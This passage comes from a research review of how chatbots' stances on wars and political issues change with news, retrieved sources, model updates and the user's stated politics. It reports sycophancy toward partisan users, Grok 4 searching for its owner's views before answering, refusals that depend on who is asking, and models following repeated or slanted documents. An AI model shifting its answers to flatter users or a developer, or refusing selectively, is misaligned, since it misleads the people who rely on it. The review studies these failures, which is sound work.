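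The link with new releases is also uncertain evidence that the companies' changes matter more than the week's headlines, because a new model often has a later training cutoff. A release can therefore introduce months of news at once, along with any new policy on political answers. If a model's view of a tariff changes on release day, an observer cannot tell whether the news or the policy was responsible. If the old and new models gave matching answers once both had the same recent articles, the new training text would be the more likely cause.

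Other studies of successive versions also find that political answers change, though not always by much. Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, found that biases in GPT models persisted across updates but also changed form. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports that seven chatbots given political quizzes, apart from Grok, had not changed significantly in response to the shift in Washington politics. That counts against the idea that companies quickly adjust their models to please a new government, but a quiz could miss changes on particular issues.

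### Refusals during the war in Gaza

Some monitoring covered a conflict while it was going on, but it measured refusals rather than stance. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system called AI Watchman that prompts models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social and political topics. The text is encyclopedic and legal to copy, so a refusal probably relates to the subject or to the request itself. Each round takes about ten days, and a new one starts every two weeks.

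Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, while ceasefire talks over Gaza were in the news, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's separate text-screening filter showed such a rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI might have been responding to outside pressure or testing a new policy on one model.

That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. AI Watchman matched each topic to about ten pages, so a rise from 20% to 60% means around four more refusals. It asks for each page only once per round, and GPT-4.1 was erratic in general. For 173 pages, the model sometimes repeated the text and sometimes refused to repeat the same text. In about 70% of its refusals, it cited the text's length as a reason.

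After a similar jump in refusals on abortion pages, Dai and colleagues ran several of the prompts 100 more times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the main page on abortion 88 times and never refused an unrelated page on skilled workers. It also refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had always repeated that page in the regular rounds. So the jump on abortion was probably real, and a single request can easily miss a refusal that happens most of the time. The researchers report no such repeats for the pages about Israel.

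Metaxa, who worked on AI Watchman, discusses the Israel refusals in a later article with Engler, *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (2026). They write that the refusals "may have substantially increased" but that such data cannot prove a causal link. Their main argument is that researchers who want to know how a chatbot answered before an event must already be collecting its answers, because nobody can find out afterward how it would have answered a question that nobody asked.

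This is easy enough for an election, whose date is known in advance, but much harder for a war. The queries also cost money. Cen and colleagues spent $33,482 on less than four months of queries, in addition to using free credits from OpenAI and Google.

### Following a war from day to day

No published study appears to have asked an assistant the same questions about its stance on a war before and after a major event, with search on and off. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) comes closest. It reconstructs the start of the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel, which began after the models' training cutoffs, so the outcome could not have been in their training data.

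The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, from the eve of the first strikes to Iran's apology to its neighbours. For each moment, they put the news articles published up to then in the prompt. The models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, answered the same five general questions each time, about what each side and other major countries might do next, whether the conflict would become a global war, and how it might end. Another 42 questions were specific to particular moments, such as whether Iran would retaliate.

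The answers changed with the news. The models first predicted that the fighting would be contained quickly and later described a long war of attrition. None predicted a world war in the usual sense at any of the 11 moments, but they came to use the term more broadly. At first they wrote about great powers joining the fighting, and after attacks on shipping and gas production they wrote about a regional war with global effects. The emphasis changed enough that a reader who compared only the tone of the answers might wrongly think the models had reversed their verdict.

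The models gave different assessments even when they were given the same articles. On the eve of the strikes, all of them identified the American military build-up as large, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight to reports of progress at the talks in Geneva and rated diplomacy as more likely than Claude did. Differences in search cannot explain this, because the researchers supplied the articles.

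The direction of the change over the 11 moments fits what was happening, as the war spread and more countries became involved. It is unclear whether the size of the change was warranted, because the researchers read the answers to the general questions and summarised how they developed, but didn't calculate how much they should have changed given the evidence. They cite Yuan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models revise their forecasts too cautiously and inconsistently when new evidence arrives. If that holds for wars, a model may change its answer in the right direction but not by enough.

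The way the researchers put articles into the prompt could also have affected the result. The collection grew from 158 articles to 1,787, far too many to fit, so they put the newest first and dropped the oldest. By the end, the models were responding mainly to the latest coverage. The researchers also kept syndicated copies as separate articles, to reflect how messy real news is. They didn't test a version without duplicates, so they couldn't tell whether the models counted the same report more than once.

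Most importantly, the five repeated questions asked for forecasts, not for views on who was responsible for the war or whether the strikes were justified. A model could revise its forecast every day without changing its view of who was to blame, or the reverse. The study also can't show how much the articles contributed, because every prompt contained news and there was no condition without search for comparison.

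Researchers already have a method for filling part of this gap. *LIVENEWSBENCH* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) tests models on events after their training cutoffs, so correct answers must come mostly from search. Systems scored from about 10% to 90%, depending on the model, the software around it and how much searching it could do. Two assistants could therefore differ about a new war simply because one of them failed to find the news. But these questions have short factual answers. A study of stance would also need to ask about blame and justification, and to check that the assistant had found the relevant reports before interpreting its opinion.

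## Do retrieved documents change the stance?

Two assistants with web search can disagree about a war because they found different articles, or because they made different use of the same ones. Several steps lie between a user's question and the answer, and slant can enter at each of them. For a question about who fired a missile at a market, the sequence that Triedman and Shmatikov describe would look something like this:

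1. The model writes one or more search queries. A query for "market missile strike investigation" will bring back different pages from one for "country A war crimes".
2. A search engine looks for matching pages. It cannot return an article that nobody has written, or one whose publisher blocks it.
3. Software ranks the pages by relevance, date and credibility, and keeps the passages that seem closest to the question.
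4. The passages go into the model's input in some order, perhaps with three copies of the same wire report.
5. The model writes its answer, drawing on the passages, its training and the conversation so far.

Even a model that weighed every passage perfectly would give a slanted answer if the search had brought back a slanted selection.

### Slanted questions bring back different sources

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested this on the war in Ukraine. Its analysts put 15 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages, which gave 300 answers (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). The questions covered five topics, with three versions of each. On refugees, the neutral version asked how European states support Ukrainians. The biased version asked whether the refugees were upsetting their host countries and taking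 resources away. In the third version, which the institute calls malicious, the user claimed to be a journalist and asked for sources about refugees plotting terrorist attacks.

The analysts then counted the answers that cited Russian state-attributed sources. This category includes state media such as RT, sites tied to Russian intelligence agencies, and sites that take part in covert influence campaigns. These sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased ones and 24% of answers to malicious ones.

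Each of these percentages comes from 100 answers. If the answers were independent, the gap between 11% and 24% would be about 2.5 standard errors, and the gap between 11% and 18% about 1.4. But each set of 100 comes from just five questions, translated and put to several chatbots, so the uncertainty is larger than that. The overall pattern is believable, but the difference between neutral and biased questions could be due to chance.

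ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for malicious questions as for neutral ones, while Grok cited them about equally often for all three versions of the questions. Gemini cited the fewest Russian sources and sometimes declined to answer. Nearly a quarter of answers about Ukraine's military recruitment cited a Russian source, while answers about refugees did so least often. Maristany de las Casas suggests that some topics are "data voids", on which reputable outlets have published so little that propaganda can fill the search results. Filtering by web address would miss some reposted articles, such as an RT article on an Azerbaijani website that ChatGPT cited in three languages.

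The audit counted citations and did not measure stance, and an answer can cite RT in order to rebut it. A request for a list of Ukrainian war crimes is also partly a request for the kind of article that Russian outlets publish. Even so, the result shows how a user's slant could affect the answer without the model agreeing with the user. By the Bayesian test, an article that the user went looking for is weak evidence, so a model that doesn't discount it will drift toward the user's view. Loaded wording can also change answers when search is off, and the institute did not run an experiment to separate the two effects, which would pair the slanted question with the articles returned for the neutral one, and the neutral question with the articles returned for the slanted one.

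### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's posts

An assistant can also turn a neutral question into a slanted search query. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering. The behaviour surprised some experts, according to The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*.

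On his first attempt, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced a case of Grok searching for Elon Musk's views before answering. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok's displayed log showed a web search for Musk's stance on the conflict, then a search of X for his posts mentioning Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok then answered "Israel".

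Grok's system prompt told it to look for sources that represent all sides of a controversial question, and did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that the model, having been told that xAI built it, connected xAI with Musk and used his views as a guide to its own. xAI gave much the same explanation four days later. It said that when Grok was asked for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also said that a fix to the model itself was coming, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025).

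The searches certainly happened, and the company confirmed why, but it is less clear how much they changed the answers. Finding out would require repeating the question with Musk's posts removed from the results, which nobody seems to have done. Another user reported a run in which Grok searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine", but two runs are far too few to link the answer to the search. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran five searches and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments, despite the one-word limit. Changing "you" to "one" therefore changed what Grok searched for, even though a person using either wording would want to know much the same thing about the conflict.

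Whether or not Musk's posts changed the stance, they could not have justified a change, because his opinion of the conflict is not evidence about who is right. Retrieving the posts was also not accommodation to the user, since the user's views played no part. It fits the developer-policy explanation only in Timoneda's broad sense, which also covers unplanned behaviour.

### What arguments do once the model has them

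Researchers who want to know how documents affect an answer can skip the search and supply the documents themselves. Triedman and Shmatikov did this in MILLSTONE, the benchmark behind their idea of open-mindedness. They took 107 disputed issues and about 1,000 human-written arguments from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that sets out both sides of American debates. Gemini 2.0 Flash rephrased each issue as a neutral choice between two positions, using six wordings, and the model under test had to pick one. It did so with four different mixes of arguments:

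- none, which gives the model's baseline;
- arguments for one side only;
- three arguments for one side and one for the other;
- equal numbers for both sides.

The researchers shuffled the order of the arguments and ran every prompt 15 times. They then gave each model an open-mindedness score for each issue:

$$OM = \frac{100}{9} \sum_{c} w_c \, |p_c - p_0| \; \mathbb{I}[s_c \neq s_0]$$

Here $c$ is a mix of arguments, $p_c$ is the share of answers in favour of the position under that mix, and $p_0$ is the share at baseline. The last term is 1 if the most common answer flips and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_c$ is 1 for one-sided arguments, 2 for the three-to-one mix and 3 for a balanced one. Suppose a model favours a position in 67% of its baseline answers, but in 14% after reading three arguments against it and one for it. The most common answer has flipped, so this mix contributes 2 × 0.53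 = 1.06 to the sum, or about 12 points out of 100.

To save money, Triedman and Shmatikov tested four of the nine models on only the ten issues that the other five models disagreed about most.

| Model | Score on all 107 issues | Score on the ten issues |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | not tested | 10.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | not tested | 9.40 |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7.14 | 7.74 |
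| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.25 | 7.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5.38 | 7.06 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 5.19 | 6.57 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 5.40 | 6.31 |
| Grok 3 mini | not tested | 5.67 |

The table is best read as a rough ranking, because its scale makes the scores look misleadingly low. To reach 100, a model would have to switch sides under every mix, even when all the arguments supported the side it was already on. A model that started out entirely on one side, switched whenever most of the arguments opposed it and otherwise kept its position would score 33. The weights are also odd as a guide to good reasoning, because they give the most credit for switching sides after balanced arguments, which usually offer the least reason to switch.

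The effect is clearer on individual issues. On whether to take down historic statues, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers were evenly split at baseline. Given only arguments for removal, it favoured removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97% of the time. With three arguments for and one against, it favoured removal 93% of the time, and with one for and three against, it opposed removal 59% of the time. These answers follow the balance of the arguments fairly sensibly.

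Other results are harder to defend. When the larger Llama model read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, it always opposed the law. Adding a single argument in favour cut its opposition to 7%. This is a very large swing, though one argument might outweigh several others if it were far stronger or if the model already leaned heavily toward the law. Eight of the nine models had at least one issue on which a lone dissenting argument moved the answers by more than 50 points. Arguments also sometimes backfired. The smaller Llama model became 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against one.

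The exact percentages call for some caution because baseline shares of 83.3% and 16.7%, which are five sixths and one sixth, recur in the results. One of the six wordings probably produced the opposite answer every time, either because the models were sensitive to it or because the scoring swapped its A and B. If the scoring was wrong, the published figures understate how far the models moved.

Adding arguments of any kind also ended nearly all of Claude Opus 4's refusals. Without them, it declined to choose in 83% of answers on gun control, 74% on reparations for slavery and 38% on legalising abortion. Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained the model to decline questions about its political views, but they do not explain why it answers when given arguments. One plausible reason is that the documents make the question look less like a request for the model's opinion and more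 like a request to judge which case is stronger. Adding irrelevant text of the same length instead would help to test this, because if the model still answered, it would not be responding to the arguments.

The refusals may also have inflated Opus 4's score. If a model mostly refuses at baseline, any answer it gives later can count as a flip. Opus 4 led Gemini by 0.89 points on the full set, but by only 0.14 on the ten-issue set, which excluded issues Opus 4 mostly refused to answer.

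MILLSTONE shows that documents can change a model's stance when the user reveals no view. But only a few of its 107 issues, such as the Iraq war and military drone strikes, involve foreign affairs, so applying this finding to a current war is an extrapolation.

### State media and disputed territory

An experiment on territorial disputes comes closer. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, collected 118 million articles from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. These include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as government-controlled outlets such as RT. The researchers gave some of these articles to four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and the smaller Llama 3.1) and asked them which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to. They asked each question in several languages,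 which for Crimea were Russian, Ukrainian and English.

The researchers varied the language of the articles and the range of countries they came from. The articles were written either in English, for foreign readers, or in the country's own language. A question in Russian came either with articles from Russian outlets only or with articles from a pool that included the state media of every country claiming the territory.

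To measure geopolitical bias, Li and colleagues compared answers in the language of the country that controls a territory with answers in the languages of the other claimants:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{Con} - \text{Non}}{\text{Non}}$$

*Con* is the percentage of answers in the controlling country's language that agree with Wikipedia about which country the territory belongs to, and *Non* is the same figure for the other claimants' languages. If *Con* is 80% and *Non* is 40%, the bias is 100%. A model that gave the same answer in every language would score 0.

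Retrieving a country's state media moved the answers toward that country's claims. The effect was strongest when a question in a country's language came with English-language articles from that country alone. The bias then exceeded 100% for Llama and Command-R, meaning that answers in the other claimants' languages agreed with Wikipedia less than half as often as answers in the controlling country's language. Because the measure is a ratio, it does not show how many answers changed. Agreement rates of 80% and 40% give a bias of 100%, as do rates of 10% and 5%.

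When asked a question in Russian, models gave a more slanted answer if they were given Russia's English articles than if they were given its Russian ones. Li and colleagues offer two explanations and suspect that both are true. Articles for foreigners may promote the country's position more strongly, and models may adopt a slant more readily when the text is in English. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but translating the same articles into the other language would, because it would change the language and keep the content the same.

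Pooling the claimants' articles made answers more consistent across languages and less biased for every model and type of source. This does not prove that the models weighed the two sides. They now drew on the same pool whatever the language of the question, so they probably got more of the same articles. A pool can also be lopsided. In the English-language state media that Li and colleagues examined for a separate comparison, Russian outlets supplied 95 to 99% of the factual statements on most Crimea-related topics. The two countries' outlets also described the same events in opposite terms, with Russian ones writing that Crimea had "rejoined Russia" and Ukrainian ones writing that Russia annexed it.

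Pooling also had a drawback, because the models' English answers then agreed with Wikipedia least. Agreement fell in eight of the 16 combinations of model and state-media setting, stayed about the same in six and rose in two. Retrieving Wikipedia articles instead raised agreement in seven of eight cases. This comparison favors Wikipedia because the answer key was based on it, though Li and colleagues describe the result as a difference in factuality.

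A real search in English would rarely return only one government's outlets. State media make up between 0.2 and 0.6% of pages in the English web crawls that the researchers analysed, though the share is much higher in some smaller languages, at 7.8% for Belarusian and 17.8% for Uyghur. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The latest jump probably happened because independent publishers began to block crawlers. These crawls are used mainly to train models, and a live search engine has its own index, but retrieval could tilt the same way if reputable publishers keep AI companies out and propaganda outlets do not.

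### Fifteen questions in a row

When people ask a search-enabled assistant several questions about the same topic, each one can trigger a new search. In *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs*, Ratnakar and Raghavendra (2025) tested whether a model's stance changes over 15 turns. They had GPT-4o write the questions for 1,180 conversations in 12 domains, such as vaccines, nutrition and climate change, but none on international conflicts. In each conversation, 30 to 40% of the questions asked for counterevidence, criticised a study's methods, or raised trade-offs and hypothetical cases. Before each answer, the model under test wrote a search query and received the top 20 pages from Google. GPT-4o then labelled the answer as supportive, critical, balanced or unclear.

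The label could change up to 14 times in a conversation. It changed 1.9 times on average for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 5.4 times for Llama 4 Maverick and 9.2 times for GPT-4o mini. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 barely changed these averages.

Ratnakar and Raghavendra attribute changes of stance to a narrow range of sources. They calculated a re-use rate, the average share of an answer's sources that had already appeared in the conversation. It was 7% for Gemini, 61% for Llama and 80% for GPT-4o mini, and conversations with more re-use also had more changes of stance, with a correlation of 0.43. They conclude that a model with few sources relies on the wording of the question instead. The evidence for this is thin, because they tested only three models, which differ in many other ways, and they neither varied the sources deliberately nor ran the conversations without search. Their overall "Chameleon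 Score" doesn't provide independent evidence, because the re-use rate is one of its three components.

GPT-4o mini changed its stance in nine of 14 turns. If it drew mostly on sources it had already used, as the high re-use rate suggests, new evidence is unlikely to have caused most of those changes.

That inference depends on the labels, however, and counts based on them are weak evidence of how often a model really changes sides. The judge's instructions define a supportive answer as one that agrees with the question's premise. A model that steadily favours vaccine mandates will agree with a question about how mandates protect people and dispute one about why they fail, so its label will change from supportive to critical although its view has not changed. A model that agreed with both questions would be labelled supportive twice, even though it had switched sides. Elsewhere, the paper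 describes the labels as a stance on the overall topic, and the judge could see the earlier conversation, so it is unclear which definition GPT-4o followed. The researchers checked 500 labels and were satisfied with them, but they published no formal agreement statistics.

### Weighing the documents, or just following them

An assistant that changes its answer because it has read a good source is responding to evidence, while one that goes along with whichever source came first is not, even if it ends up with the same answer. MILLSTONE and the state-media experiment show that documents change assistants' answers, but they cannot show whether the answers change by the right amount, because nobody knows how much an argument about statues or an article about Crimea should change anyone's view. One way around this is to change something about the documents that should not affect the answer, so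 that the right amount of change is zero.

Even the order of the documents can change a model's answer. In *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026), reversing the order of two contradictory documents changed 11 to 25% of answers to biomedical questions, depending on the model. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models contradictory sources of differing reliability. Llama models followed the earlier source far more often, GPT-4o often followed the last one, and order usually didn't affect Google's Gemma models or OpenAI's o3-mini. No model consistently followed the more reliable source, and order did not explain all the mistakes.

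Triedman and Shmatikov shuffled the order of their arguments, which keeps the order from favouring one side. In Li, Li and Zhou's study of the 2026 war with Iran, the newest articles always came first, so a model that favoured whichever articles came first would have looked as if it were following events.

Repetition is another good test because a reworded copy of a report adds no new evidence. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed matters, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, together with web documents on both sides. On a sample of 200 questions, four models read up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer. The models changed their answer in 63 to 68% of cases when the documents were different from one another, and in 70 to 77% when they were paraphrases of a single document.

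This is the reverse of what Bayes' rule requires, but it happened only as the number of documents grew. When the models had read only one or two, different documents were more persuasive than paraphrases. Part of the difference may also come from style, because a GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, while the other documents came from the web. Earlier research has found that models tend to prefer text written by a language model. Repetition mattered less when the model had started with a document from each side, which is a reason for assistants to search for opposing views.

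A stricter experiment avoids the problem of style. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or event, for instance over a date of birth. The models could not know the answer from training, so only the stated sources could guide them. They generally believed governments most, then newspapers, and individuals and social media users least. The researchers then set a government source against social media in three ways:

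- One user's table appeared twice, so there was more text but no new witness. The answers moved toward that user by 30 percentage points on average.
- Two users' identical tables appeared separately, which added both a witness and more text. The answers moved by 34 points.
- A single table named both users as its source, so there was a new witness but no extra text. The answers moved by only 6 points.

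The new witness, the only real evidence here, affected the models' answers much less than the extra text did, and the copy alone made all 13 models prefer the social media user to the government. Of the studies discussed here, this one most clearly separates updating on evidence from following the text, although it used multiple-choice questions about invented facts and did not let the models reason before answering.

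Models can even follow text that has almost no bearing on the question. Nguyen and Kim (2025), in *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?*, asked eight models whether a tweet's author supported or opposed something, such as Donald Trump or school closures. They then added an article about the subject from Wikipedia or the web. Such background can explain a reference in the tweet, but it isn't evidence of what the author thinks. They analyzed four of the models more closely on three sets of tweets. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and tweet set, the labels moved toward the stance of the added text, and these changes introduced more errors than they corrected. With Wikipedia text, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on tweets about COVID-19 fell from 64% to 55%. It is therefore probably better to keep the retrieved articles out of the input when an LLM judge scores answers about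 a war.

Asking the assistant which source convinced it can't replace such experiments. Naphade asked a Llama model with 70 billion weights which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model identified the right document on 26% of questions. Similarly, a search log like Grok's shows what the model looked up but not which result decided the answer.

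Most of the models in these tests are small or older than the ones behind today's leading assistants, and none of the tests uses questions about a current war. The preference for government sources that Schuster and colleagues found is sensible for a date of birth in a civil registry, but in a war the government is often one of the parties. A model with the same preference would give a defence ministry's denial more weight than a news agency's report on missile fragments.

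## Does it matter who is asking?

To test whether a user's stated identity changes an assistant's stance, most researchers have used American party labels, which change answers a great deal. Fewer have tested nationality, and they found much smaller effects.

### One sentence about party

Törnberg and Schimmel ran the simplest test of a stated identity. In April 2026 they gave political questionnaires to six models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1) and collected 30,990 responses. Most of the questions came from Pew Research Center surveys, which also record how Democrats and Republicans answered, so the researchers could calculate for each question whether a model's answer was closer to the Democrats' or the Republicans'.

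The researchers focused on the 500 Pew questions that divide the parties most. When the prompt gave no information about the user, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77% of these questions. The researchers then put one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to between 14 and 43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When they replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat", the share rose to between 85 and 93%.

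These shifts are much larger than random variation in the answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the prompts, the answers given to conservative users varied by only about a fifth as much as the conservative label had shifted them.

It is harder to rule out that the models were simply following an instruction. In another version, the user claimed to be a researcher studying policy attitudes at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Although this is much less like an instruction, the answers still moved to the right, but by less.

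### Why the shift was so lopsided

Törnberg and Schimmel report that the conservative label moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one. They measured how far a model's answers were from each party's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The conservative label moved the answers 0.081 closer to the Republicans' on average, and the progressive label moved them 0.010 closer to the Democrats'.

All six models showed this asymmetry, so its direction is reliable. The eightfold ratio is unreliable because the smaller shift is so close to zero that a tiny change in it greatly changes the ratio. When the researchers averaged four runs instead of using one, the progressive label's effect almost disappeared.

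The simplest explanation for the asymmetry is that a model that already agrees with Democrats on three quarters of the questions can't move much further toward them. Log-odds, which BASIL also used, account for the limited room near 0 and 100%. At the midpoints of the ranges above, the progressive label raised the share from about 74% to 89%, a shift of 1.1 in log-odds, and the conservative label lowered it to about 29%, a shift of 1.9. Most of the asymmetry disappears on that scale, because the conservative label had less than twice the effect of the progressive one.

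Törnberg and Schimmel add the idea of an "inferred auditor", a researcher who models assume is behind a bare questionnaire. If models assume this researcher is left-leaning, the progressive label gives them little new information. On the 30 most partisan questions, models inferred that the user wanted the Democrats' answer in 75% of cases with no label. That share rose only to 87% with the progressive label but fell to 19% with the conservative one. Introducing the user as a university researcher also changed each model's score by no more than 5 points, as one would expect if the models had already assumed a researcher was asking.

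Other results from the same paper count against the idea that the models lean left to please an imagined academic. When the models rated the default user's politics from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the average was 3.9, almost exactly in the middle. If the idea were right, their answers should also move noticeably to the right when the user is somebody else. But when Törnberg and Schimmel made the user an "ordinary American" or a retiree, the answers moved right by about 0.03, and a student with civics homework hardly moved them at all. A conservative Republican moved them by 0.47 on the same questions. The test isn't conclusive, because the retiree and the ordinary American both said they were answering a survey, which could still suggest a researcher in the background.

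The paper also reports that models with a stronger left lean moved further right for the conservative user, with a correlation of 0.80 across the six models. This is good evidence against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative users. The correlation doesn't help us choose between the ceiling and inferred-auditor explanations, because a model that starts further left must move further to reach the same conservative answers.

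A study with a different design supports the idea of a ceiling effect. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to give seven models political personas. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points, compared with 38 for the most extreme left-wing one. Yet the left-wing persona brought them closer to its end of the economic scale, because nearly all of them had started on the left. The models were playing a role rather than accommodating a user, but in both cases models that start on the left have less room to move left.

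These models therefore most likely lean left on questionnaires and shift toward whichever party the user states, with more room to move right. Guessing that the asker is an auditor may also have a small effect on their answers.

### Users who reveal a view in conversation

Few people announce their party before asking a question. In Timoneda's experiment, a scripted user greeted the assistant, explained why the topic was on their mind, described their view over three messages, summed it up and said thanks. The user then asked the test question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a straight answer. On most topics, the scripted users held one of five positions, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other.

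The experiment tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and three open models. It ran 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and user, or 7,500 in all. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored the answers from 0 to 10. Both were also being tested, but the main results hold with either judge alone.

Timoneda treated refusal as an outcome, so the experiment measured whom each system answers as well as what it tells them. On abortion, GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. On a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, those positions averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones. The other five systems refused at least three quarters of the time. Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and in no more than 5% of its answers to anybody else. Some of those conservatives got a liberal answer and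 others a conservative one, so the user's politics mainly affected whether Claude answered rather than which position it took.

Systems that refused to give a view at the end had sometimes already expressed one earlier in the conversation. DeepSeek refused most direct questions about abortion, but while users were still describing their views, its replies leaned further toward those views with each message. Its replies to the last of these messages averaged 2.9 for strongly conservative users and 6.9 for strongly liberal ones.

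Catalan independence is the topic closest to a territorial dispute. In the table, 0 is strongly unionist and 10 is strongly in favour of independence.

| System | Share of answers with no position | Average for a strongly unionist user | Average for a strongly pro-independence user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 2.80 | 6.95 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35% | 1.74 | 9.81 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70% | 1.38 | 2.07 (seven answers) |
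| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 2.94 | 7.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | too few answers | too few answers |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | none | none |

DeepSeek gave the two kinds of user nearly opposite answers, but usually only after they pressed. It took a position in 19% of its first answers and in at least 95% of its answers once the user asked again, so someone who accepted the first reply would have thought it neutral. Refusals can't explain the gap between the two users. Even if every refusal had hidden the answer that would most narrow the gap, they would still be about 2.5 points apart.

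Grok leaned unionist with everyone, but it took a position in 56% of its answers to strongly unionist users and only 5% of its answers to strongly pro-independence users. The scoring somewhat favours a unionist reading, because Timoneda counted "resolve it within the constitutional framework" as leaning unionist rather than neutral.

GPT-5.5's answers suggest that the ceiling explanation doesn't apply to every model. With no information about the user, its first answers averaged 6.09. The average fell by more than three points when the user was strongly unionist, but rose by less than one when the user was strongly pro-independence, although the scale left room for it to rise by almost four. Something other than the end of the scale limited the increase, perhaps a limit from training, which DeepSeek evidently lacks, on how far the model will endorse secession.

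### Settled questions and new releases

On climate change, a score of 10 represents the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. GPT-5.5, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave strong sceptics and strong believers answers that scored within 0.2 points of each other, all close to 10. Gemma declined to take a position in about half of its answers to sceptics.

Grok averaged 9.6 when it had no information about the user, 8.4 with users who accepted the science and 6.8 with strong sceptics. The score fell with both groups, so talking about the topic first seems to have lowered it whatever the user believed, and the user's own view accounts for the rest of the drop. Grok sided outright with sceptics in between a fifth and a third of its answers to them.

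Every system condemned Nazism, to sympathisers as well as to neutral users. Grok and Gemma at first appeared to soften their condemnation under pressure, but this was because of how their answers were scored. When asked for a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, they replied "Yes", and the judges, who saw that word without the question, gave it a middling or low score. The apparent softening disappeared when Timoneda rescored the short answers in context.

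Two Grok releases show that an update can change how a system treats different users while barely changing its average answer. Timoneda ran the same abortion scripts on Grok 3 in February 2026 and on Grok 4.3 five months later. Grok 3 mostly refused to answer, but when pressed it followed users in both directions, averaging 9.2 for strong liberals and 1.9 for moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 still followed conservatives, averaging 0.8 for the strong ones, but its answers to strong liberals were between 3.9 and 4.7. With refusals counted as 5, the overall averages were 5.1 for Grok 3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.3, so an audit of those averages alone would have found almost no change. The Grok 3 figures come from few answers and a single judge, and the comparison can't show whether xAI intended the change.

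### An opinion is not the same as an identity

In Timoneda's study, users stated their view on a topic before asking about it. In Törnberg and Schimmel's, users gave only a party affiliation, so the model had to guess their view. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds of cue separately.

The researchers wrote 450 American policy dilemmas in five domains, including diplomacy, and paired each with a short news item containing evidence for both sides. They asked 13 models for an opinion on the news item. Some prompts added nothing about the user. Others added a description of the user's political group, a first-person passage that argued for one side without revealing who wrote it, or both. Three LLM judges scored each answer from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

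A description of the user alone moved all 13 models toward the views typical of the user's group. Passages expressing an opinion had a less uniform effect. The gap between answers to a right-leaning and a left-leaning passage was 10.3 points for Llama 3.3 and only 1.1 for Qwen3 32B. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the opinion in the passage, with a gap of −5.2, although its gap between right-leaning and left-leaning identities was 15.8.

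The models that adjusted their answers most to fit a user's identity generally adjusted them least to fit a user's stated opinion (rank correlation −0.76). A test that used only stated opinions would therefore have rated Kimi as one of the most independent models, even though it is one of the models whose answers change most readily with a description of the user.

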